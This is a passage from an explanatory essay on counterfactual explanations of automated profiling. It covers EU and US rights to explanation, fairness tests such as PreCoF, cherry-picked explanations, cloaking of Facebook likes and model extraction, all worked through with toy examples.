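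A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, since few people could understand either. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between the result it reported to CK and the one it gave the phone company.

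The court then came close to recommending counterfactuals. It said that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court *could* find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual is therefore one acceptable form of explanation, but the ruling doesn't require companies to provide one, and national courts remain free to accept others.

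A company that relied on this passage would also have to state the reference values, which some rules omit. It is less clear whether one rule would be enough. The court also wanted people to understand which of their data the company had used, and Cora's shortest rules name only three of the five kinds of purchase the model used.

The court pointed to a different part of Article 15, the general right of access to one's own data, as the way to check whether the records are accurate. A person in Ana's position could therefore use the general right to obtain her records and Article 15(1)(h) to learn how they led to the label.

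### What is changing in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Its version of Article 22 would have listed the circumstances in which companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

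The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, have been more cautious. Their explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition. Their draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), also keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, but it would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

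None of this is law yet, so Article 22 remains as it was. The governments announced their joint position on 21 October, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

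Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies when someone bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment and in assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. It would help the applicant who needs to know whether the neuroticism label or the skills test led to the rejection.

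Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the EU has since postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, in amendments that received final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). For uses such as recruitment and credit, Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert notes that the provisions with new dates include Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. People who don't know that such a system was used are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

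Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August. A company could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and that the rules defining them do not apply yet. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific, principal reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. The duty applies whether a human or a model made the decision.

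An applicant whose notice lists "loan amount" and "income" as principal reasons cannot tell whether one or both had to change for a different decision. Importance scores leave out the same information, which a counterfactual rule would include.

The official commentary on Regulation B also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons for a refusal. A lender may look for the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. These two reference values can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

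The Fair Credit Reporting Act is more useful for people whose records are wrong. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, that person can get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

### When the label leads only to an advertisement

Suppose an insurer labels Ana neurotic and the only consequence is that she sees an advertisement emphasising security. Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't cover this. The regulation's own examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement, and an ordinary advertisement is much less serious. Guidelines from European data protection authorities allow for exceptions, such as advertising that exploits a known weakness. Repeatedly offering expensive loans to someone in financial difficulty might qualify.

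Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't help Ana either, because ordinary advertising is not among the high-risk uses. Targeted job advertisements are, so the article would help her if the label determined which vacancies she saw and this affected her significantly.

She still has other rights under the GDPR. She can ask for the data the company holds about her, which should include the label. She can also object to the use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. She can do this without arguing about whether the label is right, so she does not need a counterfactual rule, but she may never learn why the model labelled her.

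Wachter and colleagues would close this gap by having companies give counterfactuals on request for every automated decision, favourable or not and whatever its effects. One reason to do so is that companies can pass labels on to each other. If a lender later received the insurer's label and relied heavily on it, the SCHUFA ruling might apply, but by then Ana would find it harder to trace the label's source.

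### Comparing cases

Personal rules seem to make contesting a classification easier, because they refer to records that the person knows better than anyone else. Ben can explain his taxi rides, but he has little to add to a debate about whether the model gives too much weight to tobacco.

The drawback is that people whose rules rarely overlap, as in the spending study, can't easily compare their cases. If one person wins a challenge over tobacco, that does little to help someone whose rule is about clothing. People may also mistake a general fault for one that affects only them. If the bank's software files a supermarket under "pets" for all its customers, Ana's rule looks to her like an error in her file alone. Other customers with the same error may receive rules that don't mention pets.

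The Austrian court in CK's case doubted that Dun & Bradstreet had told her the truth. An expert it appointed wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, and a list of scores computed with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the company had really used the formula it gave her.

Such a list may contain other people's personal data or trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out a blanket national exemption for trade secrets. The authority or court therefore decides case by case whether CK can compare herself with others, and it can make the comparison itself if she can't.

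A company could also publish group-level information alongside the personal rules. For example, it could run the model on everyone in the class with one kind of purchase removed at a time. For Ana, Ben, Cora and Dan, who spends on subscriptions and taxis, this gives the following scores:

| Purchase removed | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dan | People who leave the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
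| pets | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| subscriptions | 4 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| taxis | 7 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| fast food | 7 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| tobacco | 7 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The table shows that a successful challenge to the use of subscriptions would benefit both Ana and Dan, and a successful challenge to the use of taxis would benefit both Ben and Dan. SEDC's explanations don't show this overlap, because SEDC reports {pets} for Ana, {taxis} for Ben and {subscriptions} for Dan. Making the table for 2,000 people and 578 features would take about 1.2 million runs of the model, which is feasible for a random forest.

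Group-level figures also leave out information. Cora never leaves the class in this table because no single change is enough for her, and tobacco seems irrelevant although one of her rules includes it. The company would have to add how often each feature appears in people's valid rules. It would also have to withhold figures based on very few people, because those could reveal what a particular person bought. The table can't replace personal rules, since someone who sees only the last column doesn't know whether they are among those who would leave the class.

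People can also pool what they learn from individual requests. Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* how six Uber drivers used their access rights to ask how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and, in a similar case, the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

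In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement, because it had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. This complaint was about procedure, so it could succeed whether or not the same kind of record had triggered each suspicion. People with entirely different counterfactual rules could therefore bring such a case together.

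Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, whose study Turki describes, fear that the Digital Omnibus would make such cases harder to win. An employer might refuse a request for data by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute, not data protection. The Council's May draft drops the Commission's test of whether a request serves purposes other than data protection. It instead requires an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. But its examples of abuse also include requests meant to disrupt court proceedings, and an employer might try to stretch that to cover workers collecting evidence.

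## What differing rules show and hide about fairness

Ana's label depends on her pets and Ben's on his taxis, yet both are in the "high neuroticism" class. Some people will find this unfair, because they think the same label should rest on the same reasons. Their argument has three premises:

1. Ana and Ben received the same label but different counterfactual rules.
2. If two people's rules differ, the model judged them by different standards.
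3. Judging people by different standards for the same label is unfair.

Premise 2 is false because the model applies the same weights and threshold to everyone. If Ana and Ben had swapped purchases, they would also have swapped scores and rules.

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) call a procedure fair if its decision logic is consistent across people or groups. They test this by comparing people with similar data. Ana and Ben have quite different purchases, so by this test their different rules are not a sign of unfairness.

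Identical rules would not prove equal standards either. Suppose the threshold were 5 for men and 4 for women. A man with Ana's purchases would receive the rule {pets}, and so would a woman who spends only on pets and scores 4. But a man who spends only on pets would not get the label. To detect the difference, someone has to run the model on the same purchases for a man and a woman.

### What one formula can still get wrong

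Using one formula for everyone guarantees that people with the same records get the same result, but not that the records are a good basis for it. For example, a formula could consistently add five points for living in a certain district, even if where someone lives is a poor basis for the result.

The best-known example of this problem is redlining, in which lenders used postcodes as a proxy for race. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) distinguishes explicit bias, where a model uses a sensitive feature directly, from implicit bias, where a seemingly neutral feature puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. Lawyers make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. If women in the toy model spent more on subscriptions for reasons unrelated to neuroticism, the weight of 3 would put more calm women than calm men in the class.

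Removing every feature that is correlated with sex is rarely a solution. In rich data, nearly every feature may be correlated with sex, and some of these features are relevant, such as an applicant's field of study in hiring. The law can allow a feature that disadvantages a group if using it is necessary and proportionate. Goethals and colleagues repeat an example in which height may be a valid criterion for hiring firefighters but hardly for hiring chief executives.

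Groups can also differ in how often the model is wrong about them. Wang and colleagues list three common measures:

- Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the model puts in the class.
- Equal opportunity compares the true positive rates, meaning the share of people *with* the trait whom the model puts in the class.
- Equalised odds compares both the true positive rates and the false positive rates.

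Equal opportunity suits outcomes that people want, such as a loan. For an unwanted label, false positives matter more. Suppose that 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men score high on the neuroticism questionnaire. The model gives the label to 24 of the 30 high scorers in each group, and also to 28 of the other 70 women and 14 of the other 70 men. The true positive rate is 80% for both groups, but the model mislabels 40% of the women who did not score high and only 20% of the men who did not, a difference that no single rule would reveal.

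One group may also need larger changes to change their classification. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that tells a privileged applicant to earn $500 more a month and a disadvantaged one to stay in a steady job for 24 more months. Even identical advice can be harder for some people to follow. For example, retaking an admission test is easier for students who can afford a tutor.

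Researchers usually check for this by averaging the cost of the changes over the people who need to make them. Barrainkua and colleagues object that this ignores how many people in each group need to change anything. They propose measuring the "social burden", which for a loan is

(average cost for qualified people whom the model rejects) × (share of qualified people whom the model rejects)

For an unwanted label, the equivalent is the average effort for false positives times the false positive rate. In the spending study, the rules for false positives had 1.79 features on average. If that average applied to both women and men in the example above, the burden would be 1.79 × 0.40 = 0.72 changes per calm woman and 0.36 per calm man. Comparing rule lengths alone would show no difference. The number of changes is also a crude measure of effort, since giving up a pet is much harder than cancelling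 a subscription.

Barrainkua and colleagues also argue against looking only at the gap between groups. The gap in this example would close if the model mislabelled men as often as women, which would help nobody. Their training method focuses on the group with the heaviest burden. On real datasets, it lowered the burden for all groups without reducing overall accuracy.

### Why one rule cannot settle the matter

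If someone's irreducible rule includes sex, the model used sex in classifying that person. The absence of sex from a rule proves much less.

If the model does not have sex as a feature, no rule can include it, but another feature may act as a proxy for it. In Adult, a well-known set of American census data, only men have the relationship status "husband". A woman could be told, without any mention of sex, that a model would have predicted a high income for her if her relationship status had been "husband".

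Alternatively, the model may use sex, but the person may have received a different valid rule. Suppose the toy model adds 2 points for being a woman. Eva spends only on pets and scores 4 + 2 = 6. Without pets she would score 2, and as a man she would score 4. Both are below the threshold of 5, so {pets} and {sex} are both valid one-feature rules. SEDC returns {pets} because it leaves the lower score. A man with the same purchases would not get the label, but Eva cannot learn this from her rule, even though nobody tried to hide it.

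The reference value can have the same effect. If most people in the training data are women and the reference value is the median, "removing" Eva's sex leaves it unchanged, so sex cannot appear in any woman's rule.

Importance scores do not solve the problem. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a feature x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a person's group is x², so it is either 1 or 4. The model uses only x, and the Shapley value of the group is zero for everyone. Yet if the score is x and the threshold is 1.5, the model gives the positive label to half of group 4 and nobody in group 1. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers altered a model to lower the importance score of its sensitive feature, but the model remained unfair.

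### Comparing many rules

Patterns that are invisible in one rule may show up across many. PreCoF (Predictive Counterfactual Fairness), a method by Goethals and colleagues, looks for explicit bias by changing only the sensitive feature and checking whether the prediction flips. In the Adult data, the model would have predicted a high income for 13 women if they had been men, but for only one man if he had been a woman. In data on young offenders in Catalonia, the model predicted that 28 foreigners would reoffend. Seven of them would have had a more favorable prediction as locals, while no local would have had one as a foreigner.

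To look for implicit bias, they remove the sensitive feature and train the model again. They then take everyone with an unfavourable prediction and change one feature at a time, trying a fixed list of values for each. CoF(j) is the share of these people for whom changing feature j alone flips the prediction, and

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j) in the protected group − CoF(j) in the other group

They illustrate this with ten pupils and a model that predicts "fail" for anyone who attended School 2 or has a low IQ. It predicts "fail" for four of the five girls and three of the five boys. Changing schools would flip the prediction for all four of these girls but only one of the three boys, so the PreCoF of school is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For IQ it is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Hobbies are closely related to gender in this example, but their PreCoF is zero because the model does not use them.

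The table gives the results for the four datasets about individuals. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

| Prediction, and groups compared | Feature with the highest PreCoF | Gap with the sensitive feature | Gap without it | Gap without either feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income: women and men | marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
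| no reoffending: foreigners and locals | national group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| above-average grade: girls and boys | school | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| passing the bar exam: non-white and white students | admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

Removing the sensitive feature, sex, made the gap much larger for school grades. Girls had higher average grades than boys, but more of them attended the school with lower grades. The model that used sex could partly make up for this. It was explicitly biased against boys, three of whom would have had a better prediction as girls. When sex was removed, the school counted against girls more heavily. Explicit bias and bias through other features can therefore work in opposite directions.

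A high PreCoF does not prove discrimination. National group is clearly a stand-in for being foreign, but people disagree about whether law schools should rely on admission tests. Goethals and colleagues leave that judgement to policymakers and legal experts.

The method also considers only rules with one feature, so it leaves out anyone far above the threshold. Suppose most women in the neuroticism class had Cora's purchases and most men had Ana's. Giving up pets would flip the label for the men but not for the women, so pets would seem to be a problem for men, even though the weight is the same for everyone and the women have higher scores. Goethals and colleagues saw a similar pattern in another dataset on young offenders. Every feature appeared more often in the explanations of people who were not African American, because those of them with unfavourable predictions were closer to the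 threshold.

They had not yet tried the method on behavioural data such as Facebook likes, where proxies are harder to guess. The large number of features would be a problem there. If an auditor tested all 578 features in the spending study for a difference between women and men at the usual 5% significance level, about 29 would appear to differ even if none did.

Other tests compare the size of the changes people need instead of which features they have to change. CERTIFAI, a tool that Goethals and colleagues discuss, compares groups by the average distance between people's data and their counterfactuals. It can detect that women need larger changes than men, but not that marital status is the reason. If it averages only over people who received the unfavourable outcome, it also has the weakness that Barrainkua and colleagues describe.

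### Should groups have the same explanations?

Mougan and colleagues propose a standard that resembles the argument about Ana and Ben, applied to groups. A model gives "equal treatment" if its explanations are statistically independent of group membership:

S(f, X) ⊥ Z

Here S(f, X) are the Shapley values that explain the model's scores, and Z is the group. To test this, they train a second model to guess people's group from their Shapley values. If its AUC is no higher than 50%, they have found no evidence of unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same definition.

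This is stricter than demographic parity. A person's Shapley values add up to the difference between their score and the average score, so if the values have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too. But the scores can have the same distribution even when the Shapley values don't. Suppose all women in the toy model spend on pets and subscriptions, and all men on pets and taxis. Everyone scores 7, so the outcomes are equal, but you could tell women from men by their Shapley values.

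This probably does not amount to unequal treatment, because the model gives subscriptions and taxis the same weights for everyone. Women and men buy different things, so almost any model that uses purchases will fail this test. The failure is still worth investigating, because the model will make more mistakes about women if taxis are a good sign of neuroticism in men but subscriptions are a poor one in women.

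Some definitions are less demanding. Wang and colleagues compare explanations only between similar people from different groups. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) compares explanations across groups among people with the same true label, and penalises differences during training. In the example, this penalty would probably make the model rely more on pets. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether pets predict neuroticism equally well for women and men.

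### Counterfactual fairness in the causal sense

Despite its name, PreCoF differs from what researchers usually call counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if its prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group *and had everything about them that depends on their group changed too*.

Suppose a woman has the same purchases as Ben and takes taxis because she feels unsafe walking home at night. The original toy model has no feature for sex, so none of her rules can include it. But as a man she would have walked, spent nothing on taxis, and scored 2 instead of 5, so the model is unfair to her in the causal sense.

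This comes closer to what many people mean by discrimination, but it is much harder to test. Knowing what this woman would have bought as a man requires a causal model of how sex affects spending, and nobody can fully check the assumptions behind such a model. Using only features that sex does not influence would guarantee counterfactual fairness, but sex probably influences most kinds of spending. Goethals and colleagues add that discrimination law in several countries does not require a causal link to the protected characteristic, so the causal test could miss unlawful discrimination.

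A counterfactually fair model can also place unequal burdens on people who want a different result. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that the same change may be harder for one group than another because the causes behind their features differ. A model that passes the causal test therefore still needs checks on error rates and burdens.

### When the provider chooses what to show

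SEDC hid the effect of Eva's sex by accident, but a company could hide such an effect on purpose. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a company can get a more convenient explanation without changing the model or the data: switch to another method, change the settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it likes the result. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

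The company's motive may also be benign, though Eva would be no better informed than if it had wanted to deceive her. In a 2024 thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, Goethals mentions providers who avoid certain explanations so as not to reinforce stereotypes, but doubts that they should have the power to decide this.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider with one or more models, one or more methods for producing explanations, and a ranking of explanations. It defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it does not come first in the provider's real ranking of all the explanations that the models and methods produce for a person.

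In one example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. Another makes her job permanent and raises her income to €26,000 and her age to 31. If the lender prefers explanations with fewer changes, the one with gender ranks first, with two changes against three, and giving her the other one instead is cherry-picking.

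But the lender could look at both and then announce a different ranking, such as closeness to her actual data. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, the distances are

- with gender: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
- without gender: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now the explanation without gender comes first. Both rankings are standard, so the choice would not look suspicious. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the lender leaves out the ranking it really used.

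### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for an auditor. With full procedural access, the auditor receives the stated models, methods and ranking, plus the code and the random seeds (the numbers that make a random process repeatable). With partial access, some of this is missing. With explanation-only access, the auditor sees only the explanations.

They tested full access on the Adult data, using a random forest and the random version of DiCE. Ten seeds gave ten candidate explanations per person. A simulated provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship status or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the closest candidate, an auditor who reran the code could see that some reported explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy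 in the first ten cases, because the reported explanations tied for the fewest changes. Among the first 100 cases, the auditor could detect the deception in eight.

Small audits are unreliable. If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of ten has about a 43% chance of including none of them. An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A ranking that produces fewer ties would also make cherry-picking easier to detect.

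With partial access, the auditor may not know the seeds and might instead look for unusually poor explanations. Hinns and colleagues tested whether this would work by varying the seeds of the model and of DiCE, with and without the ban on changing sensitive features, which gave 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so an auditor who assumed that cherry-picked explanations must be worse would often be wrong. This can happen because DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so banning some features can steer it away from useless changes.

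An auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking, even in principle, unless they can rule out some models or explanation methods, because some combination of model and method could have produced any explanation. Knowing that the model is simple helps a little. Suppose a lender says it uses a weighted sum, but one applicant is told that a higher income alone would have led to approval, and another is told that a lower income alone would have. No weighted sum can produce both results, because the weight on income can't be both positive and negative. Applicants could discover this contradiction by comparing their explanations, but most cherry-picking doesn't produce such contradictions.

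### Safeguards and their limits

Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the provider's choices in advance is better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. Providers should publish the whole procedure, including the settings, seeds, ranking and how ties are broken. They should state any limit on the search as a number of steps, because a time limit gives different results on different computers. Where chance is unavoidable, the rules could fix the seeds beforehand or require results from several seeds. Regulators and industries such as banking could agree on standard procedures instead of letting each company pick its own.

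PreCoF also leaves less room for choice, because it checks every feature and reports all the results. In a short follow-up paper, *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders recommend that independent auditors run such tests, because a model's owner has an interest in the outcome.

Hinns and colleagues concede that even perfect reproducibility has limits. If an auditor reruns the code and gets the same explanation, that shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it, and the provider may still have tried 20 other procedures and published the most flattering one. Their definition also assumes a sensible ranking, and they do not address whether that ranking is fair.

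Eva's case falls outside the definition. A company that committed to SEDC in advance, published everything and never cherry-picked would still give her the rule {pets}. An auditor with access to the model can find the problem without explanations by switching the sex of everyone in the data and counting how many labels change. This takes one run of the model per person.

If the model has no feature for sex, the auditor has to look for proxies and compare error rates and burdens. That requires knowing which people are women, but Barrainkua and colleagues point out that developers rarely have sensitive information about everyone in their data. For a personality label, the auditor also needs questionnaire answers from a sample of each group to compute the false positive rates.

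## What happens when people hide or change the behaviour named

An audit may take months, and a person who wants to lose a label may not want to wait. Someone with a counterfactual rule can instead try cloaking, which means hiding chosen records from a model so that it no longer draws a particular inference. The rule shows which records to hide. The company still has the records and the person behaves as before, but the model treats a hidden like as if it had never happened.

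### How much people have to hide

Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, measured how much work this would be for Facebook users. They used the Facebook likes of 164,883 Americans to build models for 23 characteristics, including personality, politics and drug use. For each characteristic, the class was the 10% of users with the highest scores. They removed each of these users' likes one at a time, starting with the one that raised the score most, until the score fell below the threshold. As with SEDC, the removed likes form a shortest possible rule for a model of this kind.

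Users had between 186 and 307 likes on average, depending on the characteristic, and had to hide about 7.5 of them, or 2% to 3%, to change their classification. True positives had to hide 9.9 on average and false positives 5.6. The gap was widest for the class "Muslim", where true positives had to hide 27.8 likes and false positives 2.9. Muslims' religion probably shows in many of their likes, whereas a few misleading likes can put a non-Muslim in the class.

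True positives had to hide more likes than false positives for 20 of the 23 characteristics, but for neuroticism they had to hide fewer, on average 5.7 compared with 9.2. Only 0.4% of users had a score high enough to count as neurotic, and the averages imply that about 99% of the people classified as neurotic were false positives. The figure of 5.7 may therefore come from very few people.

### How a company can make hiding harder

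These numbers depend on the company's choice of model. When Chen and colleagues switched to naive Bayes, another simple method, the average rose to about 50 likes. For neuroticism, the average was 125, compared with 2.3 for a logistic regression that used the same individual likes.

Naive Bayes calculates how much more common each like is among people with the trait than among other people, then multiplies the results. This is correct only if, within each class, liking one page is independent of liking another. Many likes occur together, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence repeatedly.

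Suppose fans of a band nearly always like the same ten pages, and each page is twice as common among people with the trait. All ten together are hardly better evidence than one, so they should raise the odds of having the trait by a factor of about 2. Naive Bayes raises them by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Now suppose one fan also likes an unrelated page that is five times as common among people with the trait, and each model predicts the trait when the odds rise by a factor of at least 8. A model that allows for the overlap gives a factor of about 2 × 5 = 10, so the fan only has to hide the unrelated page to reduce it to about 2. Naive Bayes gives 5,120, so the fan has to hide the unrelated page and eight of the band's pages to reduce it to 4.

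Naive Bayes predicted only slightly less well than logistic regression, so a company would lose little accuracy by switching to it. The company could give every user a cloaking tool and honour every request, yet still make the tool impractical to use. Users also rely on the company to compute the rule and keep the hidden records away from the model. *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* points out that many proposed privacy protections rely on a central authority in this way.

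### New records bring the label back

Even if the company cooperates, the effect of hiding a behaviour may not last. If Ana hides her spending on pets, her score falls to 3, but if she then starts taking taxis, it rises to 6 and she is back in the class.

Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, tested how long cloaking keeps working, using likes from 220,489 American volunteers. The likes had no dates, so the researchers simulated the passage of time by setting aside a random half of each person's likes, using SEDC to find which of the remaining likes to hide, and then gradually restoring the half they had set aside. Each class consisted of the people with roughly the top 5% of scores.

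The main example is John, whom a model classes as a Republican. He hides two likes, "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" (a fast-food chain), and the model no longer classes him as one. Later he likes pages such as "Sarah Palin" and "Tea Party Patriots", and the model classes him as a Republican again, although the first two likes are still hidden. By then the threshold has also risen, because everyone else has more likes.

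| John's likes | Threshold | Score with nothing hidden | Score with two likes hidden | Score with two metafeatures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| 175 | 0.194 | 0.260 | 0.225 | 0.126 |

The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which is to hide whole metafeatures, or groups of related features treated as one. The researchers sorted all the pages into 50 metafeatures by grouping pages that the same people tended to like. "Conservative" fell into a group about right-wing politics and "Chick-fil-A" into one about Christianity. Hiding both groups conceals 14 more of John's existing likes, and any page from those groups that he likes in future.

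The results for the class "male" were similar. When people hid only the likes in their rule, 57.6% were still outside the class after adding 10% more likes, and 21.5% after their likes had doubled. When they hid whole metafeatures, 86.6% were still outside it after their likes had doubled. These percentages exclude anyone who would have left the class without hiding anything.

Goethals and colleagues also tried hiding enough likes to push people well below the threshold, but the extra protection soon wore off. Hiding Facebook's own page categories protected people less than hiding metafeatures, even though it concealed more pages on average, perhaps because a category like "Public Figure" is too broad. When people hid only individual likes, those who really had the trait (true positives) returned to the class more often than those who didn't (false positives).

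The simulation probably makes behaviour look too stable, because two random halves of a person's likes resemble each other more than this year's likes resemble next year's. Someone who loses interest in politics might stay out of the class longer than the simulation suggests. But a new political movement might attract people to pages that belong to none of the hidden groups.

Hiding more also leaves less data for predictions that people may want, such as recommendations suited to their personality. John, who has 175 likes, keeps 173 visible if he hides two likes but only 149 if he hides metafeatures. Predictions of the Big Five personality traits became less accurate under both strategies, especially when metafeatures were hidden. The loss was small in most cases, but the study could not show how much users would mind it.

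Spending data would create another difficulty, because the features are shares of a total. If ten of a person's 100 transactions are for tobacco and nine are for subscriptions, hiding the tobacco raises the share of subscriptions from 9% to 10%. That could raise the score again, so the company would have to recompute all the shares before promising that hiding a set of records is enough.

### Do personal rules prevent gaming?

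Companies often keep their models secret because they worry about gaming, where people change their records to get a better result without changing what the model is meant to measure. Ramon and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that counterfactual rules greatly reduce this risk because one person's rule is not necessarily useful to anyone else.

If a company gives everyone a personal rule, everyone has instructions for gaming the model and nobody needs to share them. Ana can use her own rule, {pets}, although Ben can't because he spends nothing on pets. By contrast, if a lender looked only at income, all the refused applicants could learn what to change from one applicant's rule.

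A rule unique to one person can also be partly useful to others. Spending on shops appears in all eight published neuroticism rules, so anyone who read them would have a good idea of which behaviour to hide or change first.

Research on strategic classification treats gaming as a contest between a company that chooses a model and people who change their records if the benefit outweighs the cost. Suppose Ana would pay $20 a month to lose the label, and her subscriptions are worth $10 a month more to her than they cost. She cancels them, and her score drops to 4. If many people do the same, the company may lower the threshold from 5 to 4. That would put Ana back in the class along with everyone who spends only on pets, which can harm people who never saw a rule or tried to game the model.

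### Rebuilding the model from many rules

People can learn more by pooling their rules. Ana can tell from her records and rule that the model labels someone who spends on pets and subscriptions, but not someone who spends only on subscriptions. If she also assumes that no purchase lowers the score, she can work out the class for 10 of the 32 possible combinations of the five purchases. Ben can do this for 10 and Cora for 11, and together the three can do it for 21.

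People's rules differ, so they can't copy each other's, but the same differences make a collection of rules more informative. A hundred people with the same purchases and the same rule would together know no more than one of them.

Researchers call copying a model through its outputs "model extraction". *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) was an early demonstration using counterfactuals. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that the 2020 paper's copy of a model trained on census data agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. The attacker in that test knew the distribution of each feature.

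Counterfactuals that give the nearest point across the threshold reveal more than rules about removing features. If a model adds up weighted features and distance is measured by squared differences, the shortest way across the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In Ana's case, the nearest point lowered pets by about 0.34 and subscriptions by about 0.25, a ratio of 4 to 3. This is the same as the ratio of their weights, which the rule {pets} does not reveal.

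The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a single counterfactual of this kind can be enough to recover all the weights. With some other distance measures, such as the sum of absolute differences, an attacker needs one more counterfactual than there are features, which is 579 for a linear model with the spending study's 578 features. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries can recover a linear model exactly.

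The spending study used random forests, which are harder to copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a method that can reconstruct them perfectly. The method starts at the centre of the space of all possible records and requests the nearest counterfactual, which marks where the classification changes. It then divides the space there and repeats the process in each part until no part contains a counterfactual.

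This attack works only if the attacker can submit invented records and get the exact nearest counterfactual within any region they choose. A bank's customers have only their own transaction histories, and SEDC isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. The number of regions can also grow very quickly. Splitting each of 20 features once can produce 2²⁰ regions, or about a million.

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, derived how fast the error of a copy falls as an attacker collects more counterfactuals. For n counterfactuals and d features, the error is roughly proportional to

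n^(−2/(d − 1))

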